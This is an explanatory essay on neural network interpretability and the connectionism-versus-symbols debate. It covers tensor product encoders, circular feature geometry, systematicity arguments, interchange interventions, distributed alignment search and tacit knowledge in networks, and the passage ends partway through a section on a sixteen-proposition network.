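A network could keep track of order by transforming each item's vector according to its position. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a code that represents the ordered pair (x, y) as x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix. If the items are sums of *m* features, an autoencoder trained on this code will probably find 2*m* features, because each direction *v* appears again as *Av*. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A list of three items would produce three versions of each feature. A catalogue of features doesn't show how these versions are related,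 but researchers could see the relation if they found a single matrix that maps many features onto their echoes.

Codes that multiply features together would produce larger catalogues, because *m* features form m² ordered pairs, so 1,000 features could yield a million. The features for "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to find, while their combination is too rare to appear in the catalogue. Wattenberg and Viégas point to a real catalogue that had separate features for prepositions in scientific texts and in texts about poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions.

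Such a search might entirely miss the identifiers that link Alice to France. They only need to match within a pair and differ between pairs, so they may form no clusters and correspond to nothing in the input. Wattenberg and Viégas infer these possible problems from idealised models and don't claim to have found them in particular networks.

### Deriving four methods from tensor products

Zhang and McCoy tested whether tensor products, which bind each filler to a role, could explain why several interpretability methods work on the same network. They fitted a model called a tensor product encoder to the activations of trained networks:

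h ≈ W vec(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here "vec" writes the grid of numbers as one list, and the matrix W converts that list to a vector the same size as the network's activation vector. The encoder receives only the fillers and their roles. Training adjusts the encoder's vectors and W so that its output matches the network's activations, while the network's weights stay fixed.

They first trained six small recurrent networks, of three types, to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. All the networks performed perfectly. They then replaced the vector that each network had built from the sequence with the encoder's approximation. The networks still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average (the substitution accuracy). The encoders accounted for an average of 93.85% of the variation in activations (R² = 0.9385).

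The second set of tests used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For three models designed to represent sentences as vectors, R² was at least 0.90. Zhang and McCoy also tested three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, using the vector at the final full stop. For these, R² was between 0.64 and 0.74. They suggest the fit was worse because training hadn't specifically optimised that vector to represent the sentence.

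From each fitted encoder, they derived versions of four standard methods.

Analogies are the simplest case. Changing the middle number of 2, 1, 7 to 5 changes the vector by

W vec((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂)

where r₂ is the role for second place. Everything else cancels, so changing 3, 1, 0 to 3, 5, 0 has the same effect. It follows that

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩

In the recurrent networks, the correct vector was the closest to the left-hand side in 99.2% of tests. Analogies made with the encoder's predicted difference did at least as well and required running the network on one sequence instead of three.

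A probe for the second number has to undo W, read the second role and compare the result with each number's vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one matrix with the same form as an ordinary probe. Probes derived this way were mostly about as accurate as trained ones and often failed in the same places. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, for example, the trained probe recovered the first number of a sequence to be reversed 58.7% of the time, and the derived probe 57.3%. The derived probes for different positions use the same number vectors, which suggests that trained probes may also rely on shared structure.

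They built the sparse autoencoder with one feature for each word in each role, or 159 in all (77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs). Its average R² across the six models was 0.96. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.99, although the encoder's R² for that model was only 0.71. The encoder has to predict the activation from three words, whereas the autoencoder receives the activation and only has to reconstruct it. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the words and roles account for the whole vector.

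The fourth method, activation patching, copies vectors between runs, as in the tests with Bob's and Carla's drinks. Each prompt began with a sentence such as "the linguist will see the student" and then asked who saw the student. Standard patching replaces a vector from the run about an actor with the matching vector from the run about the linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead used the encoder to compute the difference between having "actor" and "linguist" as the subject. The two approaches had almost identical effects across all layers and token positions, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models. This is their best evidence that the structure they fitted affects behaviour.

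These results give only limited support to tensor products in particular. Zhang and McCoy specified the roles by hand, and every sentence had the same template, so the experiments don't show that a network would use these roles in varied text. The good fit also can't distinguish a tensor product from a list with one vector per word-role pair. The sentences used 82 words in three roles, and the encoders had at least 128 numbers per word vector and four per role vector. The word vectors could therefore all be linearly independent, and so could the role vectors. W could then send each of the 159 pairs to any vector. The derivations of analogies and patching would also work with such a list, because they only require each pair to contribute a fixed vector.

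Pairs that the encoder hasn't encountered are a better test, since a list would have no entry for them. Zhang and McCoy fitted new encoders to sentences in which seven occupations never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. On sentences with at least one of the missing pairs, the average R² was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on other new sentences. In a similar test with number sequences, substitution accuracy averaged 94%, with 100% for the simplest recurrent networks but only 82% for the GRU that copied sequences. R² would be fairly high anyway, because the rest of each sentence or sequence was familiar. But the encoder had still learned something about each word or number that carried over to a new role.

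### Circles, curves and layers

Some features don't seem to lie along a single direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Lee and colleagues also list studies in which language models place the numbers used in addition on a spiral.

A probe could easily identify each day of the week even if a network represented the days as points on a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and at most 0.62 with any other day's. A weighted sum with a threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Monday, and an autoencoder could likewise learn one feature per day. But seven separate features wouldn't show that the days form a cycle.

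Steering fails more clearly, because moving to the next day requires a rotation, which no single added vector can perform for all seven days. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in almost the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday's vector therefore moves it towards Wednesday instead of Friday.

In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters it has written on a line so that it can break the line at the right width. It represents the count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions, and individual sparse features cover stretches of the curve. A list of those features would be accurate, but it would split one quantity into many parts.

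Other codes use the size of a vector instead of its direction. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GRUs that encode token position in concentric layers, like an onion. Writing 2, 1, 7 as the number 217 shows why a linear method can fail on such a code. The number contains every digit in order, but no threshold separates the numbers whose middle digit is 1 from the rest, because 227 lies between 217 and 317. A decoder has to remove the hundreds before reading the tens. A code of this kind could explain why the probes recovered so little from some of Zhang and McCoy's GRUs, even though the networks reversed every sequence correctly.

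These results count against the strong hypothesis if a feature must be a single direction. Its defenders can instead allow features with several dimensions, so that an activation is a sum of points on circles and curves as well as vectors along single directions. Zhang and McCoy similarly describe tensor products as linear in several dimensions. However, the hypothesis predicts less if it allows these features, unless its defenders specify in advance which shapes a feature can have.

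Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer a different reply in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They found that a circle can form from ordinary one-direction features. They trained an autoencoder to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. Each word was a separate on/off feature with its own direction, so the linear representation formula held by design. When the autoencoder compressed each list to 1,000 numbers, the directions for the twelve months still formed a circle.

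The circle reflects which words occur together. Months that are close in the calendar tend to appear in the same passages, so giving them similar directions helps the network reconstruct both. "December" also helps reconstruct "Christmas". Interference between features is useful here, whereas the usual account of superposition treats it as noise. In a smaller test with twelve features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six numbers to represent them in. With six to ten numbers, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it put them all at right angles to each other.

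A circle in a plot of activations is therefore not enough to refute the strong hypothesis. But Engels and colleagues also moved the models' activations around the circle, and this affected the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Correlations might explain why a circle forms, but they don't explain why a model would calculate with it. Prieto and colleagues accept that correlations don't explain every structured representation and propose a separate category of features that encode values.

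The table lists each method's assumptions and limits.

| Method | Format it assumes | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weighted sum can read the property | The property is easy to read at a given layer | That the network uses the property, or that a property it fails to find is absent |
| Steering vector | The property has the same direction in every context | Changing that direction affects the output | What the direction does in the network's own computation |
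| Sparse autoencoder | Activations are sums of a few fixed directions | Candidate features that nobody had to name beforehand | That the features are the network's basic parts, or how they fit together |
| Transcoders with an attribution graph | MLP layers combine sparse features, with attention weights taken as given | Candidate steps from input to output on one prompt | Why attention selected a token, or what the error terms contain |
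| Tensor product encoder | Activations are sums of fillers bound to roles | Whether chosen roles fit the activations and extend to new pairs | Which roles the network uses in varied text, if researchers specify them by hand |

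## When does a symbolic description explain a network?

A tensor product encoder describes a network's activations as words assigned to roles. This description can fit the activations well but only summarise what the network does, just as the rules of arithmetic summarise the output of any working calculator. The systematicity debate, which began in 1988, was largely about what else a symbolic description must get right to count as an explanation.

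### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), started from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call abilities that come in such groups systematic. A traveller with a phrase book could know one of these sentences without the other, because each entry can be memorised separately. Vocabulary isn't systematic either, since a person can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

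Their argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. To think something is to be in a state that represents it. Connectionists agree, since they label the units or patterns in their models with what they stand for.
3. If both representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and each part means the same in both, a mind that can form one can form the other. If the representations had no parts, the connection between the two thoughts would be a mystery.
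4. Connectionist networks don't build representations out of parts. A network can have a unit for one thought and none for the other, because nothing in its architecture ties the label of one unit to the label of another.
5. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network, unless the network merely implements a symbol system. In that case, the symbol system explains why thought is systematic.

The third step requires parts to keep their meaning from one thought to the next. Smolensky had denied this in 1988, suggesting that a network would represent coffee differently in a can, in a tree and in a man, with only a family resemblance among the patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that some inferences are valid only if a term means the same thing each time. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This wouldn't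 follow if the two uses of "slower than" merely had similar meanings, even if both relations were transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris.

The systematicity argument concerns only short sentences that everyone understands. It was designed to avoid the stronger premise that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists had rejected that premise, pointing out that people struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

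Each of the main premises has met objections. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that no one could plausibly deny the first premise for language. For animals, they called it an empirical question, but were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. According to Griffiths and colleagues, a common reply was that people are less systematic than the premise claims.

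The third premise requires more than representations with parts, because a symbolic architecture makes systematic thought possible without guaranteeing it. If a grammar allowed "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object, a program using it would accept "John loves the girl" but reject "the girl loves John", even though its representations have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn avoid this result by assuming that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and that any noun phrase can fill either position. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later developed objections of this kind.

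In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) rejected the fourth premise because connectionists had tried many times to implement structured representations in networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn had considered one such proposal, a list of features like "John as agent" and "the girl as patient". They objected that if "John as agent" is a basic feature, it is no more closely related to "John as patient" than to "has a handle". This objection doesn't apply to Smolensky's tensor products, which combine the same vector for John with either role.

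### Implementation or approximation

*Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this conclusion creates for connectionists. A connectionist theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language of thought hypothesis. A language of thought is a system of mental representations with a syntax, like the sentences of a natural language.

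Implementing a program, in the strict sense, requires a precise and complete mapping between the program's language and machine code, as Aydede explains in *Language of Thought*. A programmer who knows Pascal, for example, can then predict what a Pascal program will do without knowing the machine code it is translated into. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that the VAX, a computer of their day, is also a network in which spreading excitation switches threshold elements, yet it processes its representations like any conventional computer. Knowing that brains are networks of neurons therefore tells us little about how they process thoughts.

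Smolensky proposed a third possibility, that symbolic laws of thought approximate exact laws about activation vectors, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

Suppose a network receives three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and its imperfectly trained weights make its output

0.98(a + b) + 1.01c

rounded to the nearest whole number. For (1, 2, 3) the total before rounding is 5.97, so the output is 6. For (40, 50, 60) it is 148.8, so the output is 149 instead of 150. "The network adds its inputs" is a good description for small numbers, but only the weights explain why it fails for large ones and by how much. If the network implemented addition exactly, any mistake would have to come from something outside the algorithm, such as damage or a lack of memory.

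Errors alone can't decide between the two accounts, because symbolic theories of the mind have always allowed for errors. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute people's trouble with nested sentences to limited memory and attention, and point out that more time or a pencil and paper often helps. Griffiths and colleagues observe that similar arguments may apply to some of the failures of neural networks on long inputs.

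The pattern of errors is more informative. If a system follows exact symbolic rules but runs short of memory, it should make errors on long or deeply nested material, whatever the content. If symbolic rules describe the system only approximately, its errors should also depend on content. Errors do depend on content when people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid, because their knowledge of the world interferes. This favours the view that the rules are approximate, but a symbolist can still argue that the system follows exact rules and a second process interferes.

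### Do the parts of a vector cause anything?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky in 1990. Aydede quotes their condition for a classical constituent, which is that the part must occur whenever the whole expression does. The written sentence "dog bites man" meets this condition because it contains the word "dog". In the tensor product worked out earlier, the dog pattern was (1, 0, 1), but the two columns of the grid were (1, 0.6, 1.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.8). No group of units has the dog pattern as its activity. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that such a grid can represent constituent structure but doesn't have any, and that absent parts can't cause what the network does next.

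The grid does affect later units in a way that depends on its parts. As shown earlier, fixed weights can recover the dog pattern from it exactly, whoever the dog bites. If a cat does the biting instead, the same weights recover the cat pattern, while the pattern recovered for the patient stays the same.

However, one can write the numbers in the grid as a sum of other numbers in endlessly many ways, and the division into dog and man is special only because of the weights that later units apply to the grid. If those units combined the columns in some other way, the dog-and-man description would still fit the grid but would not explain the output. We therefore have to examine the rest of the network, as well as the representation, to find out whether the constituents are causes.

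Fodor and McLaughlin claimed that processes can respond to structure only if its parts are explicitly present. Aydede points out that this is an empirical claim, which they supported only by asking how else processes could do it. David Chalmers tested the claim in 1990 by training a network to convert compressed vectors for active sentences directly into vectors for passive ones, without first extracting the words. Aydede sees serious technical difficulties in this approach and leaves open whether it can fully succeed.

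He argues that even success would not refute the language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a symbolic architecture as one whose representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics and whose processes are sensitive to that syntax. Their definition doesn't specify how the hardware stores the parts. A network with both properties would be a new kind of language of thought, even if it never places the parts side by side as writing does. Guarini draws the opposite conclusion from tensor products in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, arguing that connectionists can explain systematic representation without implementing a classical architecture. The two disagree partly about what "classical" should mean.

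Fodor and McLaughlin also demanded that an explanation show why minds *must* be systematic, since a network can just as easily be wired up not to be. But a symbolic program can also be written without systematicity, as the grammar with restrictions on "John" shows. Neither side persuaded the other. In the mid-1990s, *On being systematically connectionist* reported finding no major supporter of the classical view who had conceded in print that connectionists had given a non-classical explanation. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) rejected a later version of Smolensky's account, in which the vectors encode classical trees, because he thought trees with no causal role can't explain anything.

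### Networks that learn to be systematic

For a long time, experiments mostly supported the critics of networks. Griffiths and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni changed the training instead of the architecture, using meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each problem was a made-up language with its own word meanings, so memorising one language didn't help with the next. The examples might show that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "dax fep" three red circles. The network had to work out that "wif fep" means three green circles. On problems like this, the network and a group of people both gave the answer the rules required about four times in five, and the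 network also made some typical human mistakes. It still failed on some structures more complex than those it had practised.

Large language models have since weakened the argument from behaviour much further, because they produce behaviour that once seemed to need symbols without being designed to have them. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2, a 2019 model, in which about 67% of the generated sentences had a syntactic structure found in no training sentence. Models also combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes.

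Griffiths and colleagues use symbols to describe the problem and networks to describe how it is approximately solved. This follows David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which describes what a system has to solve, and the algorithmic level, which describes the representations and steps it uses. They add that networks show symbol-like behaviour only after training on language, computer code, mathematics or other data generated by symbolic systems.

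Symbolists can argue that a network trained on the products of symbolic systems might have learned to implement one. Attention heads that apply rules to arbitrary words would be early evidence of this. Griffiths and colleagues accept the possibility but say that confirming it would require a deeper understanding of how networks produce their behaviour.

In 2023, Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum gave a different defence, arguing that the best evidence for a language of thought includes perception and the reasoning of infants and animals, none of which depends on mastering a language. The success of language models does little to weaken that evidence. Models also need far more training than people. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that a person learns language from 10 to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions of tokens and perform much worse when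 restricted to a human amount. People must therefore start with assumptions that these models lack, though the assumptions need not be symbolic.

People who say a system uses symbols and people who deny it now predict roughly the same behaviour, so behaviour can no longer show who is right. But they predict different results when someone changes the system's internal states.

### Interchange interventions

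Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a symbolic description explains a network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues began applying it to neural networks around 2021. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and pairs each variable with a part of the network's state. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

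Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and we think it adds the first two before adding the third:

S = a + b

output = S + c

Suppose also that we think a certain group of units holds *S*. An interchange intervention tests this by copying the units' activations from one run to another:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). In the algorithm, *S* is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6), where *S* is 9, and save the activations of the chosen units.
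3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the chosen units' activations with the saved ones. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 is encouraging, but it doesn't show which two numbers the units hold. If they held *b* + *c* instead, the saved value would be 11 and the output 1 + 11, which is also 12. Replacing (4, 5, 6) with (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What the copied units hold | Output with (4, 5, 6) | Output with (4, 6, 9) |
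|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| All three numbers | 15 | 19 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Even perfect accuracy doesn't show whether the units have already added *a* and *b*. They might hold the two numbers separately, with the addition happening in a later layer, and every output in the table would be the same. To find out, we could look for a part of the units' activity that carries *a* alone. Copying that part from the run on (4, 6, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If no such part exists, the network has probably combined the two numbers already.

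### Distributed alignment search

In a distributed code, a variable may not have units of its own. Suppose the adding network has a layer of just two units:

u = 0.6S + 0.8c

v = 0.8S − 0.6c

output = 1.4u + 0.2v

The output works out to *S* + *c*, as it should, but each unit mixes *S* with *c*. Copying either unit from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives the wrong answer:

| Copied from (4, 5, 6) | u | v | Output |
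|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| u | 10.2 | 0.6 | 14.4 |
| v | 4.2 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.6u + 0.8v | 7.8 | 5.4 | 12 |

In the last row, we copy a direction instead of a unit. *S* equals 0.6*u* + 0.8*v*, and *c* equals 0.8*u* − 0.6*v*. We take *S* = 9 from one run and *c* = 3 from the other, then convert them back into values for the two units.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such directions automatically. It multiplies the network's activation vector by a matrix *R* that changes the axes but keeps all lengths and angles. It then swaps the first few coordinates between two runs, changes the axes back, and lets the network finish:

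h′ = R⁻¹ swap(Rh₁, Rh₂)

Training adjusts only *R*, and not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied a version of this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of checking whether an amount lies between two limits. They found that the model aligned well with an algorithm that has two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit.

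With two units, the search adjusts only one angle, but with 4,096 units it adjusts about 8.4 million numbers in *R*, so *R* might fit its training examples by accident. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy on pairs of inputs that the search hasn't used. Running the same search on an untrained network is also a sensible control.

These tests give a practical answer to Fodor and McLaughlin. In the two-unit network, *S* isn't the activity of any unit, so it fails their condition for being a constituent. But if we change *S* while keeping *c* fixed, the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts, so *S* is a cause of the output by the ordinary standard.

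The same two units also fit an algorithm with just one variable, the total *T* = a + b + c. If we copy the component along the output weights (1.4, 0.2), the output becomes 15, as that algorithm predicts. The two descriptions don't conflict, because this one is only less detailed. But conflicting descriptions can also both pass this kind of test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result that one circuit can support several algorithms and one algorithm can match several circuits. It also describes alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for a correct interpretation.

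### When any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search allows only a change of axes, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, then under conditions they consider reasonable, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that gives the same outputs.

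The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can. Every layer must give different inputs different states and have enough room for the algorithm's variables. For each output, every layer must also have states that no input produces but that would lead to that output.

The adding task shows why these conditions are enough. Suppose a network adds *a* and *b* first, and its layer has a different state for every input. To claim that the layer holds *K* = *b* + *c* instead, we label each input's state with its value of *K* and whatever else is needed to tell the inputs apart. Inserting *K* = 11 from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) must produce 12, so we assign the combination of *K* = 11 and the rest of the label for (1, 2, 3) to a spare state that leads to 12. We do the same for every other combination. The resulting map passes every interchange test, but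 it is a lookup table that we filled in by checking what the later layers output, and we could build one for *a* + *c* the same way.

This trick doesn't work on the two-unit network because the network violates one of the conditions. It has the same state for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), but *b* + *c* is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so no map can recover *b* + *c* from that state. Most large networks, however, don't discard information this cleanly.

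Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on real networks. One test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The language models in this test had random weights, so they couldn't do the task and didn't meet the theorem's requirement of correct outputs. The maps still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Since the models had learned nothing, the maps must have supplied the solution.

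The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised an older version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton if we can pair physical states with computational states however we like. A common reply was that the pairing must also hold for what the object would have done in other circumstances. Interchange interventions directly test whether it does, and Sutter and colleagues' result shows that even this requirement is too weak if the pairing is unrestricted.

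Restricting the map to a change of axes avoids such lookup tables but can miss real structure. For example, if a network stores the digits 2, 1 and 7 as the single number 217, replacing the middle digit with the one from 358 should give 257. A short procedure that extracts the digits can do this without being a lookup table, but a change of axes can't, because a single number has only one axis. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may be too limited, but without that limit we have no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity.

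A claim about an algorithm therefore has to include a claim about format. If any map from activations to variables is allowed, claiming that a layer holds *a* + *b* rules out very little. Specifying that the layer holds the sum along one direction excludes nearly all maps, so the evidence can count against the claim. This requirement also fits the view that information is explicit to the extent that the system can extract it with little computation. If a map does more computation than the network's next layer could do, finding a variable with it doesn't show that the variable is available to that layer.

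### Comparing explanations across networks

Sun and Toneva try to avoid choosing an algorithm in advance by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their test makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect how it performs the task. It checks whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if this is always true and 1 if it is true only half the time, which means the comparison can't tell the networks apart.

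They calibrated the test on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10. They designed six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour barely distinguished them. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

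Sun and Toneva then tested language models on the sentences about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If the scores are reliable, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply their explanation to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large. But Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against a GPT-2 model.

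The test measures similarity by how well a linear transformation converts one network's activations into the other's, so two networks that run the same algorithm could score low if their representations curve differently. For the language models, the test also relied on earlier work to identify which components matter.

Hu and colleagues recommend using an explanation to predict more than a change in the final output. Researchers should state what operation a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect and which quantities will and won't change. In the two-unit network, changing *S* from 3 to 9 should raise the output by 6 and leave the reading for *c* unchanged. In a deeper network, changing *S* after later layers have used it should have no effect.

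Changing one component at a time can also mislead researchers about how components depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a part of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered, whereas it didn't recover before the movement was due when they silenced the area in both hemispheres. Each side can evidently restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown. Researchers could be misled in the same way by a network with two copies of *S*, because replacing one copy might change little.

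Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the results of activation patching also vary with how researchers corrupt the input and score the output. They also cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, a symbolic description captures the shared algorithm, which a list of attention heads would miss.

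### Rules that summarise and rules that compute

In the 1990s, researchers distinguished two approaches to extracting readable rules from trained networks. One treats the network as a black box, records its outputs for many inputs and fits rules or a decision tree to them. The other translates the network unit by unit. For example, a unit with three on/off inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 becomes the rule "at least two of these are true". Such a rule is readable only if each input stands for something by itself, so this approach works poorly with distributed codes.

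LIME, a more recent black-box method, fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs near one input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports that methods of this kind can produce substantially different rankings of which features matter for classifiers with similar accuracy on the same data. The review also discusses attempts to translate a network's internal representations into logical rules that a computer can run.

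Rules fitted to a network's answers summarise its behaviour. They can help predict or check a system, but only for inputs like those already tested. The rule "add the three numbers" matches the imperfect adding network on every small example but not on (40, 50, 60). It matches the accurate network perfectly, but we can't tell from this whether that network adds *a* and *b* first.

A network computes with a rule if its internal states go through the steps that the rule describes. When asked about 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1. That method gives the right answer, but the model's features suggest that it combined the approximate size of the sum with the sum's last digit.

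An intervention could distinguish these two accounts. Suppose we replace the result of adding the last digits, 6 + 9 = 15, with the corresponding result from 31 + 52, 1 + 2 = 3. The school method then has nothing to carry, so the answer should be 83. If the model instead combines a size near 92 with a last digit of 3, the answer should be 93. The substitution that Lindsey and colleagues made in the citation example, 9 and 9 for 6 and 9, can't distinguish the accounts by itself, because 15 and 18 both carry a 1 and both methods therefore give the year 1998.

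A system can compute with a rule without storing it. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that connectionists wrongly took symbolic theories to require stored rules. A symbolic machine can have its whole program built into its wiring, but it must explicitly represent the data the program works on, such as the structure of a sentence. A universal Turing machine does explicitly represent the rules of another machine, because it imitates that machine by reading a description of it. The two-unit network resembles the hard-wired machine because it has a state for the value of *a* + *b* but none for the instruction to add them.

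## Can a network use knowledge that it represents nowhere?

In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that any system that follows rules must follow some without storing them, as the two-unit network does when it adds. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes Dennett's definition of explicit information, which requires a physical token, such as a formula, in a place where it can affect what the system does. The token must have an interpretation, and the system must have a mechanism that reads it. Information is implicit if it follows logically from explicit information. Tacit information is neither, but it still helps to explain behaviour. For example, a pocket calculator obeys the rules of arithmetic without consulting a statement of them.

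Suppose a chess program looks up the rule that a knight moves two squares in one direction and one square at right angles to it. The program also needs a way to find the rule, read it and apply it to the board. If it looks up instructions for that, it needs a way to follow those instructions, and so on. To make a move, it must eventually reach a step that it carries out without looking up instructions. Dennett's argument therefore shows that some knowledge must be tacit, but it doesn't show which knowledge. In a computer, the tacit knowledge might be only the basic operations of the circuits.

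Two networks can follow the same rule in different ways. Suppose one has a unit for each of the 336 possible knight's moves on an empty board, such as b1 to c3, and accepts a move if its unit turns on. The other counts how many columns and how many rows the move crosses, multiplies the two numbers, and accepts the move if the product is 2. Both networks accept exactly the same moves. The second has a distinct part that represents the rule, because changing the 2 to a 3 would make it accept only moves of three squares one way and one the other, anywhere on the board. The rule is tacit in the first network, which has no single part that represents it.

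Deep search is a less obvious case. Suppose a program compares moves A and B by looking four turns past each of them, with 30 options at every turn. It scores 810,000 final positions for each move, then works back from those scores to a score of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. These two scores are explicit, but no single state of the program contains the reason A is better. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, made this point in 2024 about AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with search. Someone who recorded the whole search could still work out the reason, so tacit knowledge isn't always hard to explain.

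A trained network can also make some of this information explicit. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activations on the squares of future moves were unusually important to the network's choice.

Dennett's best-known example is a programmer's remark about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Nothing in the program stated this. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways the program could still behave as if it did. It might consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to the queen only if it finds no good move. If it scores aggressive moves highly, it will often reach the queen too soon, because the lesser pieces have few such moves early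 in a game. Alternatively, good opponents might exploit its tactics to draw the queen out, so the tendency would depend partly on how they play.

Cummins also considers a program that contains the instruction to bring the queen out early. Even then, he would not say the program believes it should do so, because it executes the instruction but cannot use it as a premise in reasoning or check it against evidence. Chandler thinks the tendency is better described as a tacit desire. He responds to the objection that, on such a loose standard, planets would tacitly represent Kepler's laws by arguing that a planet's motion has no function that depends on those laws being true.

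### Sixteen propositions in one network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would follow if human memory worked like a distributed network. They thought the everyday idea of belief requires each belief to be a separate state that can be active on one occasion and inactive on another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler claims to have used the hotel and the train, so either fact would show that he is lying. We assume there is an answer to which fact Clouseau actually relied on.

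They trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". Eight inputs encoded the animal and eight the property. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

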